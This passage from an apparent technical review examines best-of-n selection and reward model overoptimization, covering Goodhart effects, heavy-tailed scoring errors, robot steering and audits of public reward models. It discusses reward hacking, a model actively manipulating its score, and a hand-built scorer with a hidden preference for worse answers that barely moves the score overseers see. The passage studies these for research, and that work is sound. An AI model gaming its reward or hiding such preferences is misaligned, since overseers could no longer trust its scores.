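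Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, using the same small proxy for both. The larger policy produced better answers before selection and gained less from it. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so selecting from the larger policy did not exploit the proxy any more than selecting from the smaller one. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

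A few measurements of the scorer may be enough to predict a whole curve. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) makes such predictions for personalized writing tasks from four statistics that describe how well a reward model ranks answers on a validation set. Over 15 combinations of task and reward model, the predicted curves up to n = 30 differed from the measured ones by 2.9 percent on average. The method still requires true scores, because it takes the vertical scale of each task's curves from a selector that always picks the best answer. These tests used ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, as the true score, and n = 30 is too small to show much about the range of n where Gao and colleagues saw the steepest losses.

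### What a gold reward model leaves out

In a synthetic experiment, the gold model is right by definition, so Gao and colleagues measured only the gap between the proxy and the labels it learned from. They name as their main limitation that they did not measure the gap between labels and what people actually want. When human labelers prefer answers that merely look good, a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference, and selection can exploit it.

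One of the paper's own examples shows how a gold model can go wrong. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy has only 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", the usual solution, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. By n = 30,000 the selected answer was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Measured quality recovers at very large n on this prompt only because the gold model scores a wrong answer above the right one. Curves for single prompts are often this uneven, and the smooth shape appears only in the average.

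The proxies might also share some of the gold model's errors, especially since all were GPT-3 models. Selection that exploited a shared error would raise both scores and look like real improvement. Quality as judged by humans could then start to decline earlier than the gold curve suggests. Aouad and colleagues reduce this risk by taking their gold model and proxies from different model families.

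A gold model's accuracy on ordinary text doesn't establish its accuracy on optimized text either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a gold judge of creative writing on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79 percent of new pairs of human-written stories. They used it to judge stories from a model optimized against another judge, and they note that the 79 percent figure does not establish how reliable it is on those stories. The same caution applies to answers that best-of-n selects at large n, since the gold model may have seen few like them.

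The upper bound that Beirami and colleagues proved matters less here, because overstating the KL divergence would stretch the curve horizontally but not change the gold score measured at each n.

### An earlier fall, with an answer key

OpenAI researchers had already seen such a decline on school mathematics, where the true score does not depend on another model's output. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced the GSM8K problems and a scorer trained to recognize correct solutions.

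"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on 7,500 training problems. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a solution was labelled correct if its final number matched the answer key. A second model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The paper calls this second model a verifier, although it gives graded scores. The solution with the highest score was returned.

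Selection worked well at moderate n. With 100 solutions per problem and the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

The share of test problems solved by the smaller system rose until n reached 400, then started to fall. Adding solutions never removes a correct one, so coverage can't have fallen and the loss must come from selection. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that fool the verifier. By the formula, n = 400 corresponds to a KL of at most 5 nats, well within the range that Gao and colleagues later explored.

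Cobbe and colleagues used n = 100 for most of their tests because it captured most of the benefit with a modest amount of compute. To make use of larger samples, they let several top-ranked solutions vote on the final number. With 3,200 solutions, letting about 30 vote gave the best results.

### Robots that choose among actions

Best-of-n is now also used to control robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces short sequences of movements. A robot can sample several sequences, predict the outcome of each, and carry out the one with the best predicted outcome. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the predictions are wrong.

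They ran the model π0.5 on LIBERO-Safety, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm must handle objects without breaking safety rules, such as avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. The test covered 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 60 cases, with ten episodes of each case per setting. At each decision, the model proposed 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75 action sequences. The scorer simulated the next five control steps of each and gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The robot carried out those five steps of the chosen sequence before the next selection, with up to 40 selections per episode.

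Because the scorer was a physics simulator, Khattar and colleagues could introduce known errors into it without changing the robot's actual environment. The first error added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. The second made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third made it respond too strongly. They used each chosen action's score from the accurate simulator as its true score, and also counted how many episodes ended with the task safely completed.

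| Scorer | n | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Over the whole benchmark, none of the errors made best-of-75 worse than taking the first proposal, but they removed much of the benefit, especially for safety. An accurate scorer cut violations by more than half, while noisy positions left both figures almost unchanged.

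All three errors caused declines on particular tasks. With the arm responding too strongly, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82 percent at n = 30 to 70 percent at n = 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. With noisy positions, the robot safely handed over a soda can in five of ten episodes at n = 5 and in one of ten at n = 75. With the arm responding too weakly, violations in a banana-placing task rose from four episodes in ten at n = 5 to eight in ten at n = 50, although the robot completed the task every time.

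These examples are weaker evidence than the averages because Khattar and colleagues picked them after seeing the results, and the drop from 82 to 70 percent is only six episodes out of 50. The drop persisted when they increased the repetitions per case from 10 to 18, with safe completion falling from 77 to 64 percent. But the scorer's predictions also got worse between n = 30 and n = 75 in that group, so this is not a case of the proxy score rising while the true score falls.

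The effect is clearer with noisy positions. In the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks, raising n from 30 to 75 increased the average predicted score from 0.182 to 0.202 but lowered the true score of the chosen actions from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. Other curves dip and recover, so the decline is not a steady trend across tasks.

Khattar and colleagues also counted how often the scorer picked an action that it predicted to be safe but that broke a rule. For the position-noise error, they replayed saved decisions, considering only the actions that the scorer predicted to be safe. These mistakes rose from 95 with the first five proposals to 161 with all 75. Part of the increase may come from difficult situations that only the larger count includes, because they left out decisions where no proposal looked safe (268 at n = 5 and none at n = 75). The count also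 rose with n under the other two errors, from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one, and there the number of decisions hardly changed.

A learned scorer can do more damage than these simulated errors did on average. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained scorers on synthetic preferences between robot actions and used them to choose among random variations of an action. With 500 training pairs, going from a single random variation to best-of-16 lowered the true return, a running total of task reward, from 755 to 530 for opening a drawer and from 878 to 375 for sliding a plate. With 2,000 pairs, best-of-n beat the single variation at every n they tried.

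In the same study, they tested a planner that blends many sampled plans, giving higher-scoring ones more weight. Within each task, the change in true return followed the same kind of curve Gao and colleagues found for language models, a multiple of d minus a multiple of d². With 500 training pairs, the initial slope was negative for both the drawer and the plate, so even gentle optimization lowered true return. The slope became positive at about 1,200 pairs for the drawer but was still negative at 2,000 for the plate.

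## Why the highest-scoring answer can get worse

A proxy score is the true score plus some error, so picking the highest of n proxy scores favours answers with positive error. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. This explains why selected answers fall short of their proxy scores, but not why they would get worse as n grows.

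### Noise shrinks the gain

Suppose the proxy score is the true score X plus noise Z that is independent of it. Both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true score of an answer with proxy score s is then

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

On average, the true score is half the proxy score if the noise has the same variance as the true score, and a quarter if the noise has three times that variance. The table shows average best-of-n results when the true score has a variance of 1.

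| n | True score, no noise | Proxy, noise variance 1 | True score | Proxy, noise variance 3 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 4.69 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.48 | 1.62 |

More noise widens the gap between proxy and true score, but the true score still rises with n in every column. The fraction of the proxy score that is real is the same at every proxy score, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. This fraction is also nearly constant for noise of any shape, as long as the noise stays within a narrow enough range.

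In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores fell at large n, so something other than well-behaved, independent noise must have caused the drop.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of four ways a measure can fail.

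Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise described above. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy score is correlated with the true score on ordinary answers but not on extreme ones. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection will then favour long answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but choosing an answer for its length doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a model that actively manipulates its score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

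"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives the gold score as d(α − βd). It interprets the shortfall in the initial slope α as regressional and expects β, which produces the decline, to be mostly extremal. The paper did not test this interpretation directly, but it fits the finding that β was smaller for larger reward models.

### The rank calibration curve

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores, so the scorer's errors affect the average result only through the rank calibration curve Q(u). This curve gives the average true score of answers at quantile u of the proxy score. It never falls for an ideal scorer and is flat for a useless one.

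Best-of-n returns an answer at quantile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected true score is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Suppose higher scores generally indicate better answers, except at the very top. Answers below the 90th percentile of the proxy score are correct 40 percent of the time, those between the 90th and 99th percentiles 80 percent of the time, and those above the 99th only 10 percent of the time. The probability that the highest-scoring of n answers is correct is then 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.99ⁿ − 0.4 · 0.9ⁿ.

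| n | Winner from bottom 90% | From 90th to 99th percentile | From top 1% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 43% |
| 10 | 35% | 56% | 10% | 59% |
| 20 | 12% | 70% | 18% | 62% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 19, and from n = 74 onwards the selected answer is worse than a random one. Every row uses the same scorer, and increasing n only moves selection from the part of the ranking where the scorer is reliable to the part where it is unreliable.

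Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive the value of one more draw. Going from n to n + 1 changes the expected true score by

∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the best answer so far lies below quantile u and the new one lies above it. In the example, this gives a benefit of 0.04 · 0.9ⁿ from crossing the 90th percentile and a cost of 0.007 · 0.99ⁿ from crossing the 99th. The benefit shrinks by 10 percent with each draw and the cost by only 1 percent, so the cost eventually wins.

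Ordinary tests of a scorer can miss such a defect. One common test is ranking accuracy, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example it is 55.9 percent. If the top-scoring one percent of answers were correct as often as those just below them, ranking accuracy would rise only to 57.3 percent, but best-of-100 would be right 80 percent of the time instead of 36. The effects differ because only about 2 percent of random pairs include an answer from the top one percent, while best-of-100 returns one 63 percent of the time.

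The smaller the defective region, the larger n must be for it to have much effect. Gui and colleagues prove that changing Q only in the top fraction δ of answers changes the expected true score by at most nδ times the range of possible scores. A defect in the top 0.01 percent can therefore move accuracy by at most one percentage point at n = 100, but it can decide most outcomes at n = 10,000. So a curve still rising at the largest n tested may fall at larger n.

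### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true score can change as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), or fall and then rise ("reward grokking"). Their theorem mainly assumes that the true score is bounded and that raising n shifts probability steadily towards higher proxy scores, as it does in best-of-n. They conclude that the true score changes direction at most once as n grows, and that the slopes of Q at its two ends determine which of the four patterns occurs.

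That conclusion is too strong. Suppose answers are correct if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is then 40 percent at n = 1, 61 percent at n = 3, 5 percent at n = 45 and 63 percent at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve never has more turns than the rank calibration curve, Q, though it can have fewer. If Q turns at most once, the four shapes are therefore the only possible ones. If the true score declines at some n by more than sampling error would explain, Q must fall somewhere.

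Where Q changes direction matters, as well as its slopes at the ends. If Q climbs steadily to a peak at the 10th percentile and then falls steadily back to its starting level, every extra draw, beginning with the second, makes the selected answer worse on average.

Khalaf and colleagues produced a decline by creating such a defect. They sampled 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt and used a small reward model to give each one a proxy score. They set the true score equal to the proxy score except at the top of the ranking, where the true score fell as the proxy score rose. As n increased, the average true score of the selected answers rose and then fell. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent of answers, the loss was noticeable from about n = 50, where a less greedy selection rule achieved a true score about 10 percent higher. At n = 50, there is a 92 percent chance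 that the selected answer comes from the top 5 percent.

### How the tail of the errors matters

Independent noise can also bend the rank calibration curve downwards if it sometimes produces very large errors. A very high proxy score can come from a good answer with a somewhat smaller error or a bad answer with a somewhat larger one. The score is stronger evidence of quality the rarer the larger error is relative to the smaller one.

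Suppose correct answers have a true score of 1, wrong ones have 0, and 40 percent of answers are correct. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given proxy score is correct under three kinds of noise. Laplace noise has tails that shrink exponentially. Student's t noise with 3 degrees of freedom has heavy tails, which shrink more slowly than any exponential.

| Proxy score | Normal noise (standard deviation 1) | Laplace noise (scale 1) | Student's t noise |
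|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 67% |
| 4 | 96% | 64% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 64% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 64% | 41% |

If a correct answer has a true value of 1 and a wrong answer 0, a score of 4 requires an error of 3 for a correct answer and 4 for a wrong one. Under normal noise, an error of 4 is about 33 times rarer than an error of 3, so a score of 4 is strong evidence of a correct answer. Under Laplace noise, each extra unit makes an error 2.7 times rarer, so the evidence stops getting stronger above a score of 1. Under Student's t noise, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of a correct answer.

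Gui and colleagues prove that, when true scores are bounded and errors are independent, the effect of increasing n depends on the error distribution. With normal errors, the expected true score keeps rising towards the best possible value. With Laplace errors, it levels off above the reference policy's average. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to that average, so if any n beats random choice, some finite n is best.

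When scoring errors are normally distributed, increasing n doesn't make the chosen answer worse, but the gains at large n are small. If answers are either right or wrong, the error rate under normal errors falls more slowly than any power of n. When the errors have heavy tails, accuracy can peak at a small n. Gui and colleagues calculate that when half the answers are correct, the best n is 5 for Student's t noise with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and between 22 and 24 with 5. Tripling the size of the noise hardly changes the best n, though it changes the peak accuracy.

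Even if a scorer has heavy-tailed noise on only one answer in 10,000 and normal noise on the rest, the expected true score of the selected answer eventually returns to the average as n grows, because those few answers end up with the highest scores. At n = 100, the effect on accuracy is less than one percentage point.

### The heavy-tail theorem

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same problem without assuming that true scores are bounded. They replace best-of-n with a system that accepts any answer whose proxy score passes a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. They assume the proxy's error is independent of the true score.

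With heavy-tailed errors, the expected true score of accepted answers returns to the reference policy's average. This requires the error to meet a slightly stronger condition than having heavy tails, and the true score to have a finite average and sufficiently lighter tails than the error. If the error's tails instead shrink faster than any exponential and the true score has no upper limit, the expected true score grows without limit.

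Both results also hold for best-of-n when no two scores tie. Given the second-highest score in the sample, the winner is a random draw from all possible answers that score higher. Best-of-n therefore behaves like a threshold rule with that score as its threshold, and the threshold rises without limit as n grows.

The same reasoning shows that independent errors, whatever their distribution, can't make best-of-n worse on average than a random pick. A better answer needs a smaller error in its favor to score above any given threshold, so the answers above the threshold are at least as good on average as the full set. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, likewise explains that utility cannot fall without limit if the errors are independent, which it assumes in order to study regressional Goodhart.

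When selected answers are reliably worse than random ones, the scorer's errors must depend on the quality of the answer. For example, Bakshi and Bose trained robot scorers on 500 preference pairs, and best-of-16 with these scorers did worse than taking a single random variation of the action.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that KL divergence gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. For any target, some policy reaches that average proxy score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the proxy score exceeds t with probability t⁻³, so that a score above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that gives such answers with probability 10⁻⁵ raises the average proxy score by about 10 or more, with a KL of only 0.0003 nats. Its true score hardly changes if true scores have light tails. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the true score could fall without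 limit if true scores have heavy tails.

Best-of-n makes no set of answers more than n times as likely, so it would need an n of at least 10¹³ to make answers scoring above one million this likely. An n of only about 600 could raise the average proxy score by 10, but the KL would then be about 5.4 nats. The KL theorem is therefore a greater concern for reinforcement learning, which has no such limit on how much more likely it can make a set of answers.

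### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues found that the public reward models they examined appear to have light tails, so they attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on quality. They allow for other explanations, such as OpenAI's reward models having heavier tails than public ones.

Suppose again that 40 percent of answers are correct. Scores are normally distributed, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Correct answers score higher on average, and the scorer has a ranking accuracy of 67 percent. But the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, so 96 percent of the answers that score above 4 are wrong. These high-scoring answers are 1.4 percent of the total. As n grows, the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer tends to zero.

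Gui and colleagues prove that, for any bounded true score with normal errors whose size depends on the true score, the expected true score of the selected answer tends to the quality level with the largest errors as n grows, provided there is only one such level. If the worst answers have the largest errors, best-of-n ends up returning the worst answers, even when the errors average zero at every level.

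Larger errors on mediocre answers can also remove most of the gain. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true score is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the mean, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to the rest. Very high proxy scores then nearly always belong to answers in the middle group, so selection stops finding the exceptional answers that the scorer rates correctly. The expected true score approaches 1, rather than the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because the best answers in the middle group need the least noise to reach a high proxy score.

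### Synthetic tests

Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of true-score distribution, error type and correlation between proxy and true score. For each, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 answers and tracked the true score up to n = 512. They counted a decline only when the drop from the peak was statistically clear. The main tests used true scores spread evenly around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 and six correlations from 0.5 to 0.95. In a separate experiment, they made the size of normal errors depend on the true score.

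| Errors | Result up to n = 512 | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Still rising at all six correlations | Best possible score |
| Laplace | No decline | Plateau above the average |
| Student's t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | Decline in all 24 cases | Average |
| Student's t, 30 degrees of freedom | Still rising at all six correlations | Average |
| Normal, larger on good answers | Highest at n = 512 in all six cases | Best possible score |
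| Normal, larger on bad answers | Decline in four of six cases | Worst possible score |

The results for 30 degrees of freedom showed no decline, but they fit the theory because the return to the average is so slow that n = 512 is far too small to show it. These simulations check the mathematics under known errors, but do not establish which kind of error real reward models make.

A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and cut the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

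Errors that were larger on bad answers did the most damage. At a correlation of 0.5, the true score peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations, to well below random choice. At 0.8, it peaked at n = 32 and still fell by 0.60 standard deviations, even though the scorer's ranking accuracy was 83 percent. At 0.9 and 0.95, it showed no decline up to n = 512.

Another set of tests used errors proportional to the size of the true score, so they were equally large on the best and worst answers. These errors caused no decline. The risk comes from errors that are larger on bad answers than on good ones.

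### A scorer that prefers worse reasoning

In all these cases, the scorer makes mistakes, but they don't favor bad answers. If they did, even slightly, the scorer could cause more harm while looking almost as good by the usual measure.

One researcher tested this on problems from MATH. Small language models wrote many solutions to each problem, and a classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions chose among them. With this ordinary, imperfect scorer, the share of correct winners often rose with n and then fell. The researcher then replaced the classifier's score W with

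(1 − ε) · W − ε · S,

where S was the score of a stronger classifier or, in some runs, whether the answer was actually correct. With a small ε, this scorer mostly agrees with the weak classifier but picks the worse solution when two are nearly tied. Correctness fell by a large amount before the average weak score of the winners dropped noticeably.

Suppose W and S are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1. With ε = 0.1 and n = 64, the winner's average W is 2.33, compared with 2.34 for honest selection, and its average S is −0.26 instead of 0. The weak score falls by less than one percent, while quality as measured by the stronger classifier falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For small ε, the loss in S is proportional to ε but the loss in W is proportional to ε², so a small shift towards worse answers barely lowers the score that an overseer can see.

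At n = 1,000 the average S is −0.36, and it keeps falling as n grows, whereas heavy-tailed independent noise would only bring it back to the average. The researcher built the preference into the formula by hand, so the experiment measures how much harm a hidden preference could do but not how likely a trained reward model is to have one.

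## Choosing a reward model and a limit on n

Choosing a reward model and a safe limit on n requires true scores for at least some answers, because a reward model's own scores can't show whether the answers it scores highest are good. Public benchmarks supply true scores for a fixed set of prompts, so a benchmark score is an easy first filter for reward models.

### What benchmark scores predict

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores on their benchmark predict best-of-n results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt, only one of them right, and earns a point if the right one scores highest, so guessing would earn 25 percent. They then ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven other test sets, with all answers generated by Tulu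 3 8B SFT. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

Part of that correlation comes from the contrast between very bad reward models and decent ones. The correlation is 0.92 across the 17 reward models for which Malik and colleagues list both figures, but it drops to 0.66 without the three lowest scorers, which they had trained on flipped preference labels. Even a large gap in benchmark score can make little difference to best-of-n results. Best-of-16 averaged 50.0 with a reward model that scored 67 on the benchmark and 49.8 with one that scored 42.

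Malik and colleagues also deliberately used a fairly weak model to generate the answers. Stronger models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, got more of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models less to choose between. The correlation may be lower for such models. A best-of-16 test also provides little evidence about larger n, since only 15 percent of the answers it selects come from the top one percent.

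Scores for a single area can be more useful than the average. The benchmark's mathematics score predicted best-of-16 results in mathematics and code especially well. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models that scored higher on its own benchmark brought larger best-of-n gains on code and mathematics problems.

Other studies found weaker links. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of personal preferences, whose rankings of reward models correlated at only 0.09 to 0.26 with the best-of-n rankings. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a scorer's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it improved best-of-n selection in image captioning and question answering. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found a weak positive correlation between a scorer's accuracy and the quality of models optimized against it.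 Benchmarks can also mislead in reinforcement learning, where *R-Align* (2026) got opposite results from two judges with comparable benchmark scores.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. To find out which tests predict how well a reward model works in training, they fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. The best predictor was a reward model's accuracy at picking the answer people preferred from a pair. A reward model's peak and final scores in best-of-32 predicted the votes less well.

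This doesn't settle which test is best for choosing a best-of-n scorer, because the training method, direct preference optimization, used a fixed set of answer pairs without a continued search for higher scores. Frick and colleagues suggest that the best-of-32 measures may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

### Setting a cap with labelled answers

Benchmarks can narrow the choice to a few reward models. Finding the right n for one of them takes a test on the intended task:

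1. Collect a few hundred typical prompts. For each, draw a pool of answers from the policy that will be used, at the same temperature, and give every answer a proxy score and a true score.
2. Split the prompts at random into two halves, keeping all the answers to a prompt together.
3. On the first half, use the pool method to calculate the average true score at each n. The n with the highest average becomes the cap.
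4. On the second half, compare the cap with a single sample and with the n that one would otherwise have used.

The second half is necessary because choosing the n with the best measured average means selecting on noisy scores. That average is partly luck, so it tends to overstate how well best-of-n will perform with n capped there.

Gui and colleagues modify this procedure by capping n only if, on the first half of the prompts, the top eighth of answers by proxy score are correct less often than answers overall. They then swap the halves and repeat, so that every prompt is used for testing once.

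In their test on a coding task with about 500 prompts and 32 answers to each, the 95 percent intervals for the gain from capping n extended 3.5 to 4.5 points either side of the estimate, so a test of that size can easily miss a loss of 3 points.

The cap on n should never exceed the pool size, even if the curve is still rising there. Gui and colleagues prove that no curve measured on a finite pool, however smooth, can rule out a later fall, because a defect too rare to show up in the pool can still determine most selections at a much larger n. Gao and colleagues predicted gold scores at n = 60,000 from data up to n = 1,000, but they could check the prediction against a gold reward model.

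### An audit of 13 public reward models

Gui and colleagues applied their version of the procedure to PPE, which has about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instruction following (IFEval). Each prompt comes with 32 answers from one of four language models, and an answer key or an automatic check gives the true score. Frick and colleagues mostly kept prompts where 10 to 90 percent of the answers were correct, so selection matters less on the full test sets than in these results.

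The audit covered 13 learned reward models on five tasks, for 65 pairs of reward model and task. For each pair, Gui and colleagues compared the average accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32. The top four were at least as accurate as the full set in 59 pairs and less accurate in the other six, all of which were on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Points lost between best n and n = 32 |
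|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |

Eurus was the only reward model with a statistically clear rise and fall as n increased. Selecting with Starling, InternLM2-7B or Nemotron did harm as soon as n exceeded 1, so the best policy was not to select with them. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so even a large reward model can do harm. The losses for the remaining two models were smaller, and the gains from capping n were not statistically clear after correction for multiple tests.

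Compared with always using n = 32, the caps raised accuracy on the held-out halves by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 pairs of reward model and task. Nearly all of that gain came from the six bad pairs, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points. For most pairs, a cap at or below 32 made no difference.

Ordinary ranking accuracy would also have worked for identifying the riskier cases. Each of the 65 pairs has two held-out halves, which makes 130 cases, and a cap on n brought a clear gain in nine of them. When one of those nine was compared with one of the other 121, both chosen at random, the accuracy of the top-scoring answers identified the riskier case 98.3 percent of the time. Ranking accuracy did so 97.2 percent of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

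The table shows why. On MBPP+, four of the six reward models had a ranking accuracy below the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. These four could not tell right programs from wrong ones anywhere in the ranking, not just at the very top.

The sensible first step is therefore to measure the reward model's ranking accuracy on the intended task, which requires only one right and one wrong answer per prompt. A reward model that scores near 50 percent should not be used to select answers at any n. If the model passes this test, the full curve is still needed to choose n, because ranking accuracy doesn't show where to cap n and can miss a defect among the highest-scoring answers. The audit can't rule out such defects either. A flaw in the top 0.1 percent of answers by reward affects about 3 percent of selections at n = 32 and 63 percent at n = 1,000.

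The spread of the top proxy scores can be measured without labels, but it identified the riskier case only 35.5 percent of the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes a different label-free measure of the risk of drawing too many samples. Its theory concerns very large n, and how to tell from real data which pattern applies at a practical n remains an open problem.

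Results also depended on which model wrote the programs. When Llama-3-8B wrote them, the four that Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points between the peak and n = 32. The other five bad reward models also did better than average on some models' programs and worse on others'. A limit on n measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another, including the next version of the same model.

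Gui and colleagues compared the wrong programs that the six reward models ranked among the top four with other wrong programs. The highly ranked ones were about 13 percent longer. They were also more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it, but less likely to contain examples or checks. They looked more polished, although this comparison can't establish that polish caused the high scores.

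A deliberately naive scorer that rewards verbosity performed badly at the top of its score range on all five tasks, so the method can detect failures outside code. However, the learned reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may fail on different tasks or not at all.

### When the input format changes

Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled test with larger pools, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems, and four reward models scored them. None of the reward models showed a statistically clear decline up to n = 256 when they received the question and answer in the normal way.

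They then gave the reward models the answers without the questions. For one of the four, the Tulu-3 8B reward model, accuracy on the MATH problems now peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256. Removing the questions also changed other things, so the drop does not by itself show that a reward model needs the question to score an answer.

Chat-based reward models read a conversation in a fixed template, normally with the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's. The answer-only test removed the question and also made the answer the user's message, leaving no assistant message. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gui and colleagues tried two more versions that kept the normal template. One replaced every question with "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with the wrong question.

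| Input to the Tulu reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Points lost by n = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only, as user's message | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Question omitted, normal template | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question, normal template | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The clear decline disappeared once the template was back to normal, even though the question was still missing. The missing question therefore can't explain the failure by itself, and the change of role probably contributed. No version kept the question while moving the answer into the user's message, so nobody has isolated the effect of the role change. The failure was also specific to one reward model and one dataset. Another of the four reward models, Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model, was still improving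 at n = 256 with the same answer-only input.

The answer-only and wrong-question inputs differ by only about three points in ranking accuracy, but they have opposite effects among the highest-scoring one percent of answers. Those answers were correct 3.1 points less often than average with answer-only input, and 2.3 points more often with the wrong question. Because a formatting mistake can make an otherwise safe n harmful, anyone running best-of-n should test the reward model with exactly the template that the finished system will use.

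### HedgeTune

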